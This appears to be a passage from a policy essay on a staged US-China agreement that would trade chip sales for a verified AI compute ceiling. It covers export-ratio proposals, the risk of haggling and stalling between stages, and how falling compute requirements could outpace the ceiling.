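In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the group's later *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better to start with domestic rules. It argues that American limits would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese developers draw on would be less capable.

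Other proposals regulate chip sales without asking China for a limit. AI Frontiers estimates that the American lead over China in total compute is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggests allowing sales that keep the lead at about 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, would stop sales whenever the lead fell below 10 to 1 and resume them when it recovered.

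Under either rule, China's access to chips would depend on an American estimate of its total compute, and China would gain nothing by accepting inspections. An overall ratio could still cap sales in Stages 2 and 3. The declarations would make the estimate more accurate, and the panel could update it every quarter. AI Frontiers warns that one mistake in the yearly estimate Moolenaar suggests could affect a whole year of orders.

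In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recommends tightening export controls while the two governments coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI. He would not trade chips for limits. His approach could produce a hotline or shared safety tests, which require few concessions from China. It is much less likely to produce a compute limit, since the Chinese experts Beall met raised export controls before anything else.

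### Haggling, stalling and speed

Dividing a deal into stages gives the governments more chances to bargain, and each can threaten to block the next stage unless it gets better terms. The best protection is to settle the size of every stage in Stage 0, so that later meetings decide only whether the listed facts are true. This moves most of the bargaining to the beginning and makes Stage 0 more likely to overrun. Governments can still haggle over facts, as they did over North Korea's declaration.

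China might also accept the rentals in Stage 1 and keep postponing the ceiling. In the example, it gains 10 a quarter during the delay, and its own chip production keeps growing. The rentals should therefore lapse at month 12 unless the ceiling takes effect, with one extension of 90 days. Washington could also stall by refusing to certify compliance to avoid selling chips. If its inspectors deadlocked the panel in Stage 2, it would lose a ceiling worth 50 a quarter to avoid a loss of 25 from the relief.

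The hardest objection to answer is that AI may advance faster than the stages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. To restrain the same capability after two years, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^27 operations to about 1.1 × 10^26. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed the original ceiling but less than 11 months to exceed the new one. Inspectors would then have to find the cluster sooner than the example's four-quarter lag allows.

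A single invention could suddenly make the problem worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The panel should therefore review the ceiling every six months, and the governments should shorten the response lag before Stage 3. A lower ceiling would also increase the burden on China, and Stage 3 can absorb an increase of only about a fifth.

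The governments could save time by announcing the ceiling on the first day and verifying it later. At first they would have only intelligence and public evidence to rely on, but either could drop the ceiling if it suspected the other of cheating. Whether that would be fast enough depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a plateau, a question that former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman posed in January 2026, quoted by Brookings. If AI reaches a plateau, 30 months is a reasonable time to build up to wider chip sales. If superintelligence is a year away, the governments would need a ceiling within weeks and would have to leave most of the chip exchange until later.
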